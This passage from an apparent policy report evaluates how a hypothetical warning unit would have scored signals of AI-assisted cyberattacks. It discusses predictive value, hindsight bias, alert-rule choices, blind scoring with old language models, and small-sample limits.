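Neither would have led to an action alert, because no one had yet used a similar ability in a known harmful attack. The unit would have sent three notices, one of which was right, and one action alert, which was also right. The positive predictive value (PPV) of its notices would be 33 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 79 percent. If the limit were three years instead of two, the 2024 notice would count as right and the PPV would double.

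The list is also too short. It contains warnings people still remember, and a real unit reading 400 items a week would have seen many forgotten ones. A proper test would start from everything published in a few randomly chosen weeks of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### Scoring when you know the answer

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. When students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

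Hindsight affected the search for signals, which started from a known rise in attacks and so turned up things that pointed towards one. It may also have biased the scores. A panel in August 2025 might well have given the extortion case a 2 for novelty because criminals had been extorting hospitals for years, and then there would have been no notice until April 2026.

The rules themselves are the worst problem. The action alert depends on open-weight models, which the NCSC named as a cause in November 2026. Anyone designing the unit in early 2025 might have chosen another rule, and the lead time depends heavily on that choice:

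| Conditions for an action alert | Date met | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful attack in which AI did much of the work | August 2025 | About 12 months |
| The same, plus an official test showing that a model can complete a whole attack | April 2026 | Over 4 months |
| The same, plus a comparable model that anyone can download | June or July 2026 | 1 to 3 months |

The first rule looks best here only because the attacks did rise. In another field, it might have produced an expensive false alarm after every worrying news story.

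One remedy is to have people score the signals without knowing the outcome. They would see profiles containing only what was public on a given date, with names and dates removed. These would be mixed with profiles from subjects where nothing much happened. This works less well for famous cases, since almost any security expert would recognise the espionage campaign. Scorers from another field would be less likely to recognise it but would also know less about security.

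Another way is to use old language models. A model with no internet access and training data that ended in mid-2025 has no information about what happened in September 2026. Researchers could give several such models the profiles and the form and see whether their scores crossed the same thresholds. The models' scores may differ from a human panel's, so researchers would first have to compare the two on signals whose outcome nobody knows yet.

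Even with perfect blind scoring, the unit would have only one case to score. If it caught that one rise, its measured sensitivity would be 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 100 percent. A unit that sent alerts at random might have done as well. Measuring sensitivity to within ten percentage points would take about 80 cases, and no country will have 80 separate surges in AI-assisted attacks. The unit would therefore have to build most of its record on smaller predictions, such as the month in which an open model will first complete AISI's 32-step attack.

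The unit could also start with other people's existing predictions. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The unit could record the prediction now, agree with the NCSC on what would count as such an attack, and check it in November 2028.
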